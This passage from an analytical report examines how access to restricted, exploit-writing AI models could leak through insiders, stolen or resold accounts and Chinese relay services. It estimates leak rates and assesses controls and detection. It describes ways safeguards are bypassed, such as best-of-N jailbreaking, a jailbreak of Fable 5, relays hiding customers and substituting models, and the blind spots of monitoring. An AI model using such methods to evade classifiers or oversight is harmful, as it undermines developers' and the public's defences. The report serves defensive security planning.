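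He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, his house and other property. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker.

Williams admitted to costing his employer $35 million. That figure comes from his own estimate of what two of the eight items were worth, so the full commercial loss could be larger. Nobody has published an account of how buyers used the tools. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code, so it had spread beyond his first customer.

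### A developer who gave away the CIA's tools

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016. The agency's employees have to pass a background investigation and a polygraph test. For a time he also administered one of the servers on which his colleagues built the tools.

In March 2016 the CIA moved Joshua Schulte to another branch after disputes with a fellow developer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* reports that in April he used his administrator's powers to restore his own control of a project he had lost. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of all developers' administrator rights to another division.

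But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session that still worked after he lost his rights. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore those rights, break into the backups and copy the complete archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home. The CIA apparently didn't learn of the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the archive on 7 March 2017, 321 days later.

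Prosecutors said Schulte committed the theft in revenge for how the CIA had handled his earlier security breaches. They said the theft cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and operations at risk. Judge Jesse Furman said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024). Schulte was sentenced to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak but also for possessing child sexual abuse images.

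Schulte's theft surfaced in about a third of the time Williams's took, probably because WikiLeaks wanted publicity and Operation Zero's customers did not. An insider who sells a restricted model is therefore likely to go unnoticed for longer than one who wants publicity.

### A base rate from American espionage

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the US government has collected such cases for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, covers 209 Americans who committed offences related to espionage, including leaks to the press and failed attempts. More than half held a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, when they began.

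| Offence began | Offenders | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Cleared offenders per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 1.4 |

To turn these counts into a rate, one also needs the number of people with clearances. The government has published regular totals only since about 2010, and they have mostly been between four and five million. If the figure was four million throughout 1990–2015, clearance holders accumulated 104 million person-years. Dividing the 37 cleared offenders by that total gives:

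37 / 104,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year

That is one known offender a year for every 2.8 million people with a clearance. The rate would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year if there were three million clearance holders on average, and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ if there were five million, so the uncertain headcount makes little difference.

Grimes's estimates, based mostly on whistle-blowers, ranged from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The espionage rate is about 11 times lower than the bottom of that range and nearly 700 times lower than the top. If it applied to 2,000 people using a restricted model, the chance of an insider leak in a year would be 0.07%, low enough that a developer could reasonably stop worrying about insiders.

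The true rate is almost certainly higher, because the 37 are only the people whom the authorities caught and publicly named. The count also omits spies whose employers quietly let them resign. Some spies go undetected for decades. Herbig describes Ana Montes, the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who reported to the Cubans for 17 years. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30. A spy who started in 2005 and went undetected for as long as the Myerses would not appear in the statistics until 2035. The fall from five cleared offenders a year in the 1980s to 1.4 since 1990 may therefore be partly due to spies who have not yet been caught.

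Most people with a clearance also have little that a foreign buyer would pay for. Of the 37 offenders, 26 held Top Secret clearance or higher, whereas roughly a third of clearance holders had access at that level in the mid-2010s. If that share was the same over the whole period, people with Top Secret access offended at nearly five times the rate of other clearance holders. In a trusted access programme, every user has something valuable to sell.

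The data also leave out lesser betrayals, such as letting a friend try an AI model, because courts don't convict people of espionage for them. The contractor in the April 2026 case may have intended only to let a friend try the model.

If the authorities learn of one offender in ten, and one clearance holder in ten has anything worth selling, the rate rises a hundredfold to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and 2,000 users have a 7% chance of an insider leak in a year. Both fractions are guesses, but they put the rate from the espionage data in the middle of Grimes's range. For deliberate insider leaks, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per user per year seems a fair planning assumption, which gives 2,000 users a 0.2% to 18% chance of a leak each year.

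With ten users at each organisation, the top of this range is 0.1% per organisation per year, which only matches the bottom of the range suggested by Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws. Individual insiders therefore probably account for a minority of the risk, unless organisations have many more than ten users each or the model is much more tempting than ordinary secrets.

### What a night with the model might be worth

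Herbig found that money was a motive for 28% of the espionage offenders who began after 1990, compared with 45% in the 1980s, and that 68% of the recent group received no payment. Divided loyalties came next at 22%, followed closely by grievances and the wish to please someone. About 60% of the recent offenders volunteered, as Williams and Schulte did, so an employer that watches only for approaches by foreign agents would miss most of them.

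Still, exploits sell for far more than most employees could otherwise earn. Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams $240,000 for the first item, $2 million for the second and $500,000 for the eighth, Zero Day reports. Some contracts promised more for updates, for instance if the software's maker fixed the flaw and Williams found a way around the fix. In September 2023 the broker advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain phone exploits.

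Time with an exploit-producing model has no comparable price, so its value has to be inferred. Mythos Preview took one night to produce an exploit for Anthropic's engineers. If a night's work sold for as much as Williams's first two items, it would be worth $240,000 to $2 million. If a broker would buy the results of only one night in ten, the average would be $24,000 to $200,000 a night.

This could easily be too high. Williams sold tools that professionals had built and tested for demanding customers, and he promised support. Many AI-written exploits work only if the attacker already has an account on the target machine, which makes them less valuable. Prices should also fall as more people obtain such models, since brokers pay more for exploits that are scarce. The temptation is probably strongest early in the head start, when few people have the model and most flaws are still unpatched.

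The estimate could be too low for some buyers. Williams could offer only what Trenchant had already built, whereas someone with a model can produce exploits to order. A government that wants to break into a particular ministry's systems might pay much more for a custom exploit than a broker pays for a general tool.

A higher price would raise the leak rate, but less than proportionally, because only some offenders are motivated by money. If they make up 28% of offenders and their number rises tenfold while the others stay the same, the total becomes about 3.5 times as large. Paying staff well doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024, and over the whole period he collected about $1.3 million from the broker, less than his employer paid him.

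### What the controls catch, and what they cost

Background checks failed in both court cases and for the other clearance holders among Herbig's offenders. Nobody knows how many people the checks turned away, so these failures don't show that checks are useless, but they do suggest that initial checks become less useful over time. Schulte had been at the CIA for four years before his theft. More than half of Herbig's recent offenders were 40 or older when they began offending, and by then a first investigation may be decades old.

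Later checks often depend on what employees choose to report. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at the US Pacific Command, gave defence secrets to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. He had to declare contacts with foreigners, and he put a masculine version of her name on the form. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison, the same as Williams.

The developers mostly let each member decide which employees to trust. Government-style vetting for every user would take months and shut out many of the volunteers who maintain free software, some of whom live in countries where an American company could hardly investigate them. Such vetting seems worth the delay for the few people who can access the weights.

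Need-to-know limits reduce how much one insider can steal. If a company splits 500 unpublished flaws among ten teams, a dishonest engineer can take only 50. The limits don't constrain administrators, though, and both Williams and Schulte had administrator-level access. The limits can also hinder security work. If two teams had each known of only one of the two Chrome flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, each might have thought its flaw less urgent than it was.

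Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree to a sensitive step. Schulte acted alone, at an hour when he could count on nobody else being there. If restoring access rights or opening the backups had required a second person's approval, he would have had to recruit a colleague or find a way around the system. Recruiting an accomplice is possible. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began, 21 worked with someone who had access to secrets.

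Requiring two people to approve each action is too slow for everyday use of a model, because a single scan of a large program can involve thousands of requests. The rule suits rare and dangerous steps, such as exporting a file of working exploits, granting administrator rights or moving the model's weights. Even then, a water company with one security specialist may have nobody to give the second approval.

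Named logins, which tie each request to one person, require little more than a security key and some inconvenience. At Trenchant, a trustworthy record of who had copied which files might have saved the developer's job. But a log's usefulness depends on how well it is protected from the people it covers. Schulte deleted his traces, and Williams could inspect every log on the closed network.

Hosted access has an advantage over both of those arrangements because a bank's employee can't delete the records on Anthropic's servers, even with full control of the bank's own network. Zero data retention removes much of that advantage. The developer's own administrators are in much the same position as Schulte, so logs of their activity need to go to a system they can't alter.

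Monitoring can catch misuse while it is going on. The CIA's managers spotted Schulte's first abuse of his powers within weeks at most, but they missed his open session. An employer can prevent this simply by ending all of a person's open sessions when it removes their rights. It can't take back what they remember, though, and ten of the 62 offenders without a clearance relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

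Outsiders cannot easily judge how well developers spot misuse by vetted users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one that involved Mythos- or Fable-class models was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. But Anthropic included only the most notable cases, and it had needed an outside tip to learn that suppliers' workers were misusing Mythos Preview.

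Security teams' normal work also includes the activity a monitor would look for. Suppose one user in a programme of 2,000 is working for an outsider, and the monitor flags 90% of dishonest users and 1% of honest ones each month. It would flag about 20 honest users for every dishonest one, and each alarm might mean asking a bank why its staff wrote an exploit. A false-alarm rate of 1% would be very good for users whose job is to attack systems. Many specialists still seem willing to be monitored. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which they accept closer surveillance in return for the models without their filters.

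A warning is of little use if the wrong person investigates it. Trenchant lost another exploit even after the FBI warned it, partly because the man overseeing its inquiry was the thief. An investigator from outside the unit, with no access to the exploits, would have cost Trenchant very little and would not have slowed its engineers.

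## Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An outsider who can use an employee's account doesn't need a corrupt employee. Sellers already supply access to the public versions of Claude and ChatGPT to people who can't or won't sign up themselves, mostly in China, where the American developers don't allow their models to be used. The same methods could give outsiders access to a restricted model, although far fewer accounts have that access.

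### How an account reaches someone nobody vetted

Criminals steal passwords and API keys from companies that pay for AI models through a cloud provider. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, calls this "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received fraudulent cloud charges in the hundreds of thousands.

Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the security firm CrowdStrike studied. An attacker had a long-lived key to a cloud account that could not yet use the provider's AI models. The attacker gained wider permissions, turned on access to the models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in an initial two-minute burst. Because the developer of a restricted model also has to approve each customer, the same attack would probably work only if the account's owner already belonged to the programme.

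Colleagues share accounts too. Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers to save money, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In a trusted access programme, sharing would often be more innocent. An engineer might lend a login to a colleague who is still waiting for approval. This is still a leak because the colleague isn't authorised, and the developer's records will show the colleague's activity under the engineer's name.

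Other accounts are fake from the start. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examined an AI video company that offered free trials and found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts over three years, from 251 internet addresses. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Fortune (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

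### How a relay works, and why it is cheap

Many of these accounts are used by relays, servers that accept requests from customers, forward them to the AI developer through accounts the operator controls, and return the answers. Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station". The AI developer can see the relay's address and account but not the customer's.

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a chain of suppliers behind each relay. Merchants sell accounts and payment cards to the operators of account pools, who combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another when the developer closes one. Relays buy from the pools and sell to the public. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so closing one relay leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and a replacement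 can be running within hours.

Relays can undercut the developers because their operators often pay little for what they sell. They collect free credits for new customers, split one flat-rate subscription among several people, or pay with stolen cards. Some secretly send requests to a cheaper model. Qian also reports that operators may earn more from selling records of customers' requests than from selling access, though nobody has verified how common this is. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June about privacy breaches and illicit data trading.

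These records would be especially dangerous if a relay offered a restricted model. The operator could keep a copy of every exploit a customer requested, so one stolen account could supply exploits to both the customer and the operator.

### Servers, prices and payments

Press coverage gives two very different sizes for the relay market, both from the security firm Team Cymru. The firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data, and its total later passed 80,000, according to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. Cimpanu (2026), in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, rounds the early count to 10,000. Further scanning would find more relays even if no new ones had opened, so the later figure doesn't mean that the market grew sevenfold in a few weeks.

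Neither figure is a count of accounts or customers. Team Cymru examined one cluster of 304 US-hosted relays more closely and found that over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to it, about 13 per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But this cluster may not be typical, and an address can belong to one person or a whole office.

The scan probably also missed part of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, all but 58 ran one of two related programs from the same developer. Lenhard found a different pair of programs on almost every relay he examined, and SOCRadar notes that 11 of 17 relays in an academic audit used the pair Lenhard found. The researchers apparently examined different groups of relays.

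Seventeen of Team Cymru's relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests or the answers. Ordinary programming work could also produce a lopsided ratio, because a coding assistant sends long stretches of code with each request and may get only a few lines back. The traffic doesn't show whether any relay had access to a restricted model.

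Prices are easier to observe, because the sellers advertise. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* found that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were in this business. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column about that report, gives the price as 10% of the official rate. Other estimates go lower:

| Source | Price as a share of the official rate | Basis |
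|---|---|---|
| Qian | Usually 10% to 30%, sometimes 5% | Public discussions, informal conversations and desk research |
| Okta | 10% to 30%, and 5% to 15% at one seller | Advertisements on forums and messaging services |
| Lenhard | 2.2% at the cheapest of 49 relays, 5.9% at the tenth cheapest | Median discount at each relay he tracks |

Lenhard also gives an example with a mistake in the units. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which he describes as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent". The 0.13 is the number of yuan a customer pays for each dollar of usage, whereas his wording would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package costs around $60, or 1.8% of the official price, which is close to the largest discount in his list.

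His account of how the market works is less well supported than his prices. Willison (2026) points out that its main source was a single Chinese-language forum thread. Anonymous posters there claimed, without proof, that people earn millions by using models' answers to copy them.

Most customers seem to pay through WeChat or Alipay. In a survey of 100 relay services, Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40% also accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. Chainalysis can't confirm why, but if customers were rushing to try the new models, a restricted one would presumably attract buyers too.

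Individual sellers can be small. Okta examined two, and both had accidentally exposed their user counts. One had 881 users and the other had fewer than 1,000.

### The claim that a restricted Mythos model was for sale

In June 2026, reports claimed that someone had resold access to claude-oceanus-v1-p, an unreleased Anthropic model thought to be a successor to Mythos Preview. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the resale took place through a relay in China within hours of the model reaching approved testers. The alleged price was $16 per million input tokens. Anthropic reportedly responded by pausing access for the wider group of testers.

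As VPN Central points out, only third parties had reported Oceanus in testing channels. Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the resale or that it had paused testing in response.

Even if the advertisement was real, it doesn't prove that the seller had the model. In their audit of 17 relays, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany found that operators often substituted other models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for the official version. The operator controls everything the customer receives, including any label that names the model.

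The researchers could detect the substitution because they had the official Gemini to compare it with. A buyer of Oceanus had no official version for comparison, and answers that seemed good could have come from any strong Claude model. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, a seller had an even better substitute, since the Fable models are Mythos models with safeguards. A buyer could have told a Fable model from a Mythos model only by asking for help with something the safeguards block.

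The price doesn't show whether the seller had real access either. Cyber Security News describes $16 as well above Anthropic's standard enterprise prices, but it is 36% less than the $25 that Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview. A seller with real access could charge far more than an ordinary relay because nobody else had the model. A fraudster could charge the same price for the same reason, and would make a larger profit by supplying something cheaper.

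The claim would be much stronger if Anthropic matched a buyer's requests to a tester's account in its own records, or if someone with official access gave the same difficult security tasks to both versions. Nobody appears to have published either kind of evidence. A real leak is plausible, particularly after suppliers' workers misused Mythos Preview that spring, but substitution explains the published evidence equally well.

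A separate suspicion about Chinese access circulated in Washington the same month. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the US government had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) links the suspicion to Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The government's evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion therefore does not corroborate the story about the reseller.

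### What an identity check proves

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. If the check works, it proves that the person on the document was present when the account was verified, but it doesn't show who uses the account afterward.

Account sellers can exploit this gap. Qian reports that middlemen recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and someone else then uses the account. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it is hard to say how often it happens. Worldcoin, which identifies people by their irises, had a similar problem. Sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30, slightly more than Mythos Preview's official price for a million input tokens.

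The US export order of June 2026 exposed the same limit. It required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone for nearly three weeks (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

Developers could repeat the selfie check every day or at every login. This would stop someone who had bought an account, but not a user who passed the check and then ran requests for a friend. It also wouldn't work for programs that use an API key, since a program can't take a selfie.

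Identity checks still make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts and harder for a banned user to return with a new email address. They also deter honest people from lending a login, because the developer knows whose it is. In a trusted access programme, though, each organisation's administrator decides who gets an account, so a false identity is probably most useful to someone applying as an individual, which Anthropic's lowest tier allows.

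### Why a vetted account is a different kind of target

Unlike the easily replaced accounts that the relay market depends on, a vetted organisation's account is hard to replace, which affects both how a thief would use it and how likely the developer is to notice.

| | Ordinary account | Vetted organisation's account |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Anyone eligible can open one | Probably a few thousand users |
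| After the developer closes it | The seller switches to another | The thief has to break in again |
| Who might notice misuse | Mainly the developer | The developer and the organisation's own security staff |
| What a thief gains | Cheap use of a model with safeguards | Exploits that few other people can produce |
| Likely buyers | Many customers at a low price | One buyer at a high price, or none |

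A thief with a Mythos login would be unwise to advertise it on a relay. Anthropic could pose as a customer, send an unusual request and search its records for it. Hundreds of strangers using one account would also stand out. Keeping the login or selling it quietly to one buyer would be safer and perhaps more profitable, given that a Russian broker agreed to pay Peter Williams $2 million for a single exploit.

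Measurements of the relay market are therefore least likely to capture the most serious thefts. A public offer of a restricted model is more likely to be fraudulent than a private offer, and a lack of offers would be only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a login.

Nor is close monitoring certain, given zero data retention and members too small to check their own logs.

### Five compromises a year

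Suppose that a programme has 200 organisations with 25 users each, and that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of ending up in the wrong hands. The expected number of compromised accounts is:

200 × 25 × 0.001 = 5 per year

If compromises are independent, they will occur every 73 days on average, and the programme will have only about a 0.7% chance of going a whole year without one.

The 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many honest accounts the stolen ones in the relay studies came from. It implies that an organisation of 25 users has a 2.5% chance of a compromise each year, which is above the 0.1% to 1% suggested by Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws. A higher figure seems reasonable, since a login is easier to lose than a confidential notice, but 2.5% could be too high for organisations with good security.

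To bring the expected number of compromises below 0.1 a year, a developer would have to cut the risk per account from one in 1,000 to less than one in 50,000. Its controls would have to stop 98% of compromises. Even then, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be nearly 10%.

Three controls could limit the use of stolen credentials. Hardware keys make a stolen password useless on its own. Restricting access to fixed network locations blocks requests from addresses the organisation hasn't registered. Short-lived credentials replace a permanent API key with one that expires after, say, an hour.

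If the three controls worked independently, each would have to stop about 73% of the compromises that got past the others, because 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 is about 0.02. But they mostly stop the same attacks, those by an outsider who has copied a password or key. They do much less against a user who cooperates with the attacker or a computer that the attacker already controls.

The next table divides the five compromises among four routes. Both the division and the success rates are guesses.

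| Route | Expected per year without the controls | Share the controls stop | Expected per year with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 2.0 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Copied API key | 1.5 | 99% | 0.015 |
| User shares or sells access | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Attacker controls the user's computer | 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 81% | 0.94 |

The controls almost eliminate the first two routes, but the total is still more than nine times the target of 0.1. To reach the target, the controls would have to stop about 96% of the compromises through sharing and infected computers, which better passwords and keys can't do. The developer would need other measures, such as giving users a separate computer for the model, or would have to accept fewer users. With two users per organisation instead of 25, the same controls would reduce the total to 0.075, as long as those two didn't share their logins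 with the other 23.

The controls also have weak points. Okta argues that passkeys, sign-in credentials that can be tied to a device, would make mass registration uneconomic, and it has not yet seen one used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound for accounts that bots open in bulk. Its claim that passkeys are impossible to share is too strong, because one employee can hand a physical key to another. An attacker can also take over a session after the user signs in.

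Restricting an account to a fixed network location stops a thief on another continent, but not one who has already broken into the organisation's network. It is also awkward for staff who work from home. If they connect through the organisation's network first, anyone who steals their login for that connection will appear to be at the approved location.

Short-lived credentials mainly limit how long a thief can use them. Some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM in March 2026 still worked in August, whereas a one-hour credential would have expired the same day. Even an hour with an exploit-producing model is useful to a thief. Programs that use short-lived credentials also need a way to get new ones. Okta recommends having the program exchange a secret for each new credential, but a thief who copies the secret can do the same. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker used a long-term key to obtain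 temporary credentials.

### Legal action against resellers

Since technical controls can't remove the demand for stolen accounts, some American writers want the government to pursue the sellers. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Washington already has the tools to do so. The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, so finding them is not the main difficulty.

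Just Security, a law and policy site, proposes escalating penalties. These include placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed foreign organisations, and a new sanctions order under the president's emergency economic powers. The proposal targets Chinese companies that train their models on American ones, but the government could try similar measures against relays and the merchants who supply them.

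The sanctions on Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's exploits, are a recent precedent. To impose them, the State Department used a law against the theft of American trade secrets for the first time. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* explains that the sanctions block any property the broker has within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with it. The law would probably cover someone who sold unpublished exploits stolen from a Glasswing member, but it is less clear that it covers a relay that breaks Anthropic's terms by reselling ordinary subscriptions.

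Sanctions would also have little direct effect on a seller in Beijing who takes yuan through WeChat and owns nothing in America. They could have more effect on the 40% of relays that accept cryptocurrency, because stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins. But those relays could stop accepting stablecoins, and most of their customers could probably pay in yuan.

Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. But export rules cover the release of existing technology, and a remote user receives only the model's answers, which don't exist until the user asks for them. Harvard Law Review calls the rules a possible "strained fit" for this reason. It adds that in May 2025 the government withdrew the rule containing a category that would have covered model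 weights.

Prosecutors could charge resellers with computer fraud or wire fraud. Tremblay, writing about Chinese state hacking, notes that such charges run into jurisdictional problems. An American court can indict someone in China but can rarely bring them to trial. Charges might work better against suppliers, including sellers of verified accounts or payment cards, in countries that cooperate with the United States.

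Politics can hinder action against companies even when the law is clear. In mid-June Reuters reported that the government planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek. The administration did not follow through. A Lawfare article cites this as an example of how action against individual companies conflicts with the wider trade relationship, but still describes such action as a promising deterrent.

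In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects that it is unfair for American developers to train on other people's writing and call it fair use while Washington describes Chinese training on American models' answers as an attack. This is a serious objection to punishing companies for what they do with a model's answers. It is a much weaker objection to punishing someone who steals a bank's login to produce exploits, which would be wrong whatever the rules on training data.

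China could act against the relays itself. Its regulations require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and most relays have done neither. Qian found that small operators usually escape punishment and that the risk rises as a business grows. But Qian also found that the Chinese government currently has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models.

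## Detecting a leak, ending it and limiting what it yields

The harm from a stolen account depends largely on how long the thief can use it. A developer that closes stolen accounts within days can have several stolen a year and still preserve most of the defenders' head start.

### Reversible and permanent leaks

The developer can end a leak of hosted access by closing the account. Copied weights and published exploits are permanent leaks, although an exploit becomes less useful as users install the patch.

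Let Λ (the Greek capital lambda) be the expected number of leaks per year across the whole programme, and let T be the length of the head start in years if nothing leaks. As before, the chance that at least one has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−Λt). A permanent leak ends the head start at once, so the average loss is this chance added up over the whole period from 0 to T:

T − (1 − e^(−ΛT)) / Λ

A reversible leak costs only the time until the developer ends it, which is the detection delay, d. The programme can expect ΛT leaks during the head start, so the average loss is about:

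ΛTd

Suppose that 200 holders each have a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year, which is close to the rate for Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws. Λ is then 0.4. With a head start of nine months and a delay of 14 days, permanent leaks would shorten the defenders' head start by 37 days on average, and reversible ones by about 4.

Both averages include the 74% chance that nothing leaks in those nine months. If a permanent leak happens, the defenders lose 144 days on average, slightly more than half their head start.

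The next table adds two higher leak rates from the earlier estimates of compromised accounts, 0.94 a year with strong login controls and 5 a year without them. The short formula slightly overstates the loss because it counts overlapping leaks twice and includes days after the head start has ended. The table corrects for both errors.

| Leaks per year | Days lost if each leak lasts 1 day | 14 days | 60 days | Forever |
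|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 37 |
| 0.94 | 0.7 | 9 | 35 | 77 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 47 | 139 | 202 |

If a developer finds reversible leaks twice as fast, it can admit twice as many equally risky holders without increasing the loss from those leaks. Faster detection doesn't reduce the loss from permanent leaks.

The figure of 4 days is probably too optimistic, because an intruder keeps any exploits the model has already written. If those stayed usable for 60 days after the account closed, attackers would benefit for 74 days per leak, and the average loss would be up to 22 days. But a few exploits are less useful to attackers than the model, so the actual loss is somewhere between 4 and 22 days.

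### How developers look for intruders

Named accounts let a developer compare each person's activity with their usual habits. Software can flag a new device, unusual working hours or an interest in programs that the employer doesn't use.

Such records sometimes identify the intruder as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced fake accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company linked other accounts to Moonshot, another Chinese developer, because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. But one engineer's borrowed login would leave far fewer traces than a large network of accounts, which leaves signs such as synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

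Developers also use classifiers to judge what a request is for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers on the public model block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming work more often.

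Classifiers are much less useful for catching intruders on a restricted model, because its legitimate users also ask for exploits. A developer could respond to a doubtful request with something milder than a block, such as making the model refuse more while staff check who is using the account. OpenAI has trained Astra, its public model, so that the company can make it refuse more for users it has flagged as high-risk.

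Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. Each variation might look like an ordinary question, so the developer has to store the requests for a while and examine them together.

Capping the number of exploits an account can produce limits what an intruder can take and can reveal the intrusion. Suppose a member normally produces five exploits a week for its own testing and the developer caps its account at ten a week. An intruder who shares the account for 14 days can take about ten exploits before the cap blocks both users, and the member would probably notice being blocked. But a hospital under attack might hit the same cap when it most needed the model.

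Location checks are easy to apply but easy to get around. JPMorgan Chase has cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. But an outsider can route requests through a server in an approved country. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes an AI platform for life scientists that reached Claude from unsupported countries through computers in the United States.

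### How long an intruder can go unnoticed

The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had been using it for 14 days when Bloomberg reported the story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they still had access. Anthropic had given no public sign of noticing them, and it ended their access by day 21. A 21-day delay raises the average loss in the earlier example from about 4 days to about 6.

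The group reportedly avoided security work, so a filter for dangerous requests would have had little to detect. The best clue would have been that the contractor had no reason to use Mythos, which an account's permissions can show even when its requests look harmless.

A more harmful intrusion lasted about as long. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into several companies and stole their keys for AI services. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, which have more safeguards than Mythos.

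Both cases probably understate the typical delay, because they are leaks that someone discovered, and a few undiscovered leaks can raise the average a lot. If four in five leaks end after 21 days and the rest last until the head start is over, the average delay is about 44 days and the expected loss is 13.

Closing an account doesn't always keep the user out. After Anthropic banned the life scientists' platform in May, the operator returned within days and later used consumer subscriptions under new identities. A thief who loses a vetted account would have a harder time getting back in, unless they still control its owner's computer.

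### Requests the developer cannot see

Many companies don't want an AI developer to keep their requests, which may contain customers' records or unreleased code. They can ask for zero data retention, under which nobody stores a request once the model has answered it. They can also use a model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many companies. In Bedrock's strictest mode, Amazon doesn't save requests or answers, or share them with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

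Securosis, a security research firm, considers this separation a large part of Bedrock's appeal, but the separation also makes leaks harder to investigate. Mythos Preview was available through Bedrock before Anthropic required data retention for newer models, so Anthropic may have no records to review for members who used it there.

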